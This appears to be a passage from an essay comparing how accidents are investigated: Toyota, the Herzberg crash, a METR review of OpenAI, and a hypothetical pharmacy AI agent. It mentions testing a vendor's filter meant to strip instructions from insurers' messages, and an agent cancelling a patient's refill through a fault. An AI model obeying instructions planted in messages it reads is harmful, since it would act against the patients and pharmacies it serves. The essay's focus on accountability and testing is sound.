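The Toyota and OpenAI cases show that investigators with extensive access can still miss important evidence. NASA had what it called unrestricted access, but it never received the monitor chip's code and, according to Barr, it relied on false statements about the rest. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. An investigator should therefore ask for a list of every component and record, and test the company's main technical claims. In the pharmacy case, if the vendor said a filter removed instructions from insurers' messages, the investigator should send a test message through it.

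A public inquiry can also help later investigators. NASA described the kind of software failure that could open a throttle without leaving an error code, and Barr's team then looked for it. Barr had more time, more of the code and NASA's work to build on, so his results do not show that party experts are generally better than a government team. If Barr's team had gone first, NASA might have known to check the memory protection.

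When a family settles early, later discoveries cannot change the payment. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled two months before the NTSB's preliminary report. A family may reasonably prefer certainty to years of litigation, but by settling it gives up much of its power to obtain answers. Every civil claim against the manufacturer or operator in these three car accidents ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed the evidence.

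A settlement can make the facts public. The pharmacy patient's daughter could insist that the vendor publish the results of the reruns and the log with her mother's medical details removed. The vendor would probably want to pay less in return, since publication could encourage other claims. A prosecutor who accepts a plea could also require an agreed statement of what happened.

Four events are far too few to show which procedure is most accurate. Three involved cars, all four were famous, and none went through an inquest or had a court-appointed expert. An accident is also more likely to get a second inquiry if somebody disputes the first, so a collection like this exaggerates how often procedures disagree. No one knows the cause of the crash in *Bookout* well enough to say whether either side was right.

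AI agents make a better comparison possible. Researchers could build a simulated pharmacy agent with a known fault, record it cancelling a refill, and give the same records and model to a mock jury, two opposing experts, a neutral panel and a team working like an accident board. Unlike a crashed car, the agent can run again for each group in the same condition. The researchers could then count how often each group found the fault, how long it took and how often it confidently blamed something else.
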